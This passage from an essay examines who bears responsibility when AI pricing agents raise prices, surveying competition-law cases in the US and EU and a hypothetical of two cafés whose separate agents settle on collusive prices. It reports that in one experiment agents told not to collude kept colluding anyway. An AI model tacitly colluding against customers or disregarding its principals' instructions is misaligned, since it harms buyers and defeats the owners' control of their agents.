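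Hodgson (2025), in *Patterns, Prices, and Powers*, doubts that bypassing people's judgement is a fault peculiar to markets. No large society could give each member a veto over its economic structure, and its legal system bypasses individual judgement too. Prices also leave people with choices that commands would remove. He thinks Hussain makes a better argument in his early chapters, about the powers that markets create. For example, a poet who can't make a living because nobody likes poems has less to object to than one who can't because the only man rich enough to buy poems dislikes them.

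Hodgson distinguishes the powers of legislators, regulators and central bankers, major business figures such as chief executives, and ordinary buyers and sellers. This distinction helps divide responsibility in an agent economy. A household whose agent accepts the first offer it sees has almost no power over the market, but a developer that supplies the same agent to a million households has a great deal, because a small change in training could alter what restaurants everywhere have to do to win customers. If the developer knows that its agent takes the first offer and leaves this habit alone, it is a much better candidate for blame than the household, although neither wanted slow restaurants to fail. Legislators can change what the developer must test or disclose, so they also bear some responsibility once they know about the habit.

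### High prices without an agreement

Competition law already has to deal with this problem, because pricing software can raise prices even when no one has clearly agreed to raise them. Cases in which people did agree are easy. In 2016 the British authorities pursued two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon who had promised not to undercut each other and had programmed their software accordingly. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* quotes the complaint "Presume your software is broken", which an employee of one firm made to the other when the arrangement failed.

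In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. A high price alone doesn't violate it, so customers who sue must show that sellers acted together. Federal appeals courts have reached different results in two cases about hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels in August 2025, and the Third Circuit revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels in July 2026.

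The two decisions may be compatible, because the alleged facts differed. Kelley Drye's *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026) explains that the Atlantic City hotels allegedly fed current, private data into the software and accepted its recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the Third Circuit also relied on the allegation that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying such data. The Ninth Circuit had said that its analysis might change if the software company had shared confidential data among the hotels. The Third Circuit decided only that the claims were plausible enough to proceed, and nobody has yet proved them.

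Customers are now using the same theory against McDonald's in two lawsuits filed in October 2026, which allege that its restaurants coordinate their menu prices through a shared system that learns from their sales data. *When Does a Burger Chain's Pricing Tool Become Price Fixing?* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that independent owners run about 95 per cent of the chain's American restaurants and may compete with one another. McDonald's denies the claims and says that these owners set their own prices.

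European Union law also covers *concerted practices*, in which firms coordinate without a formal agreement. The 2016 Eturas case involved Lithuanian travel agencies whose booking platform automatically capped their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* adds that firms remain responsible for their software even when their managers claim to know little about how it works. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors have addressed algorithmic pricing since 2023, according to Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices*.

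Suppose two cafés each buy a pricing agent from a different company. Each owner asks for the highest long-run profit, and each agent sees only the other café's menu prices. Much like the sellers in the experiments, the agents settle on a price above the competitive level, charging £1.93 for a coffee instead of £1.47. The owners have never spoken, pooled data or accepted a common rule.

| How sellers reach the high price | United States, Section 1 | European Union |
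|---|---|---|
| They agree, and software carries it out | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| They knowingly pool private data in common software and mostly follow its advice | A claim can proceed | Can be a concerted practice |
| They use common software, with no pooled private data | Common use alone may not be enough | Depends on what they knew and accepted |
| Their separate agents learn it alone | No agreement to point to | Very hard to reach |

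A café customer pays 46p too much in every row. Yet as the law stood in November 2026, the owners in the last row had probably broken neither Section 1 nor the EU's rules on coordination. Mondaq calls this a fundamental challenge, because competition law has historically required some form of agreement or concerted practice. The law starts, much as Hayek does, with whether people intended the result together.

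Plant's argument suggests that the owners might still be answerable, since they could learn from published experiments what such agents tend to do. But punishing them for the price alone would be difficult. A court would have to work out what coffee would have cost under competition, and a café that raised its price because its rent had gone up might look just as guilty. It is also unclear what an honest owner should do. She can't reasonably ignore her competitor's menu, and in the experiment described in *Institutional AI*, telling the agents not to collude did not stop them.

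Changing the rules for the future is easier. In September 2026 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement that would bar Pinnacle, a rental housing manager that used RealPage's software, from using pricing algorithms that rely on other landlords' private data. A legislature could extend this approach to the two cafés, for instance by requiring companies to test each pricing agent against copies of itself and against rival products before selling it. This wouldn't require proof that anyone had intended high prices. Once legislators have good evidence of the problem, the case against them is stronger than the case against the café owners, because only legislators can change the rules for everyone at once.

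The emphasis on agreement can also hinder people who want to prevent a bad result. In Critch's story of the production web, company boards might all have preferred a slower race but never managed to negotiate one. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow down AI development. According to The Legal 500, the complaint cites a public call by Anthropic's chief executive for "coordinated pacing". The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, but say competitors are not allowed to respond by agreeing to restrict competition.
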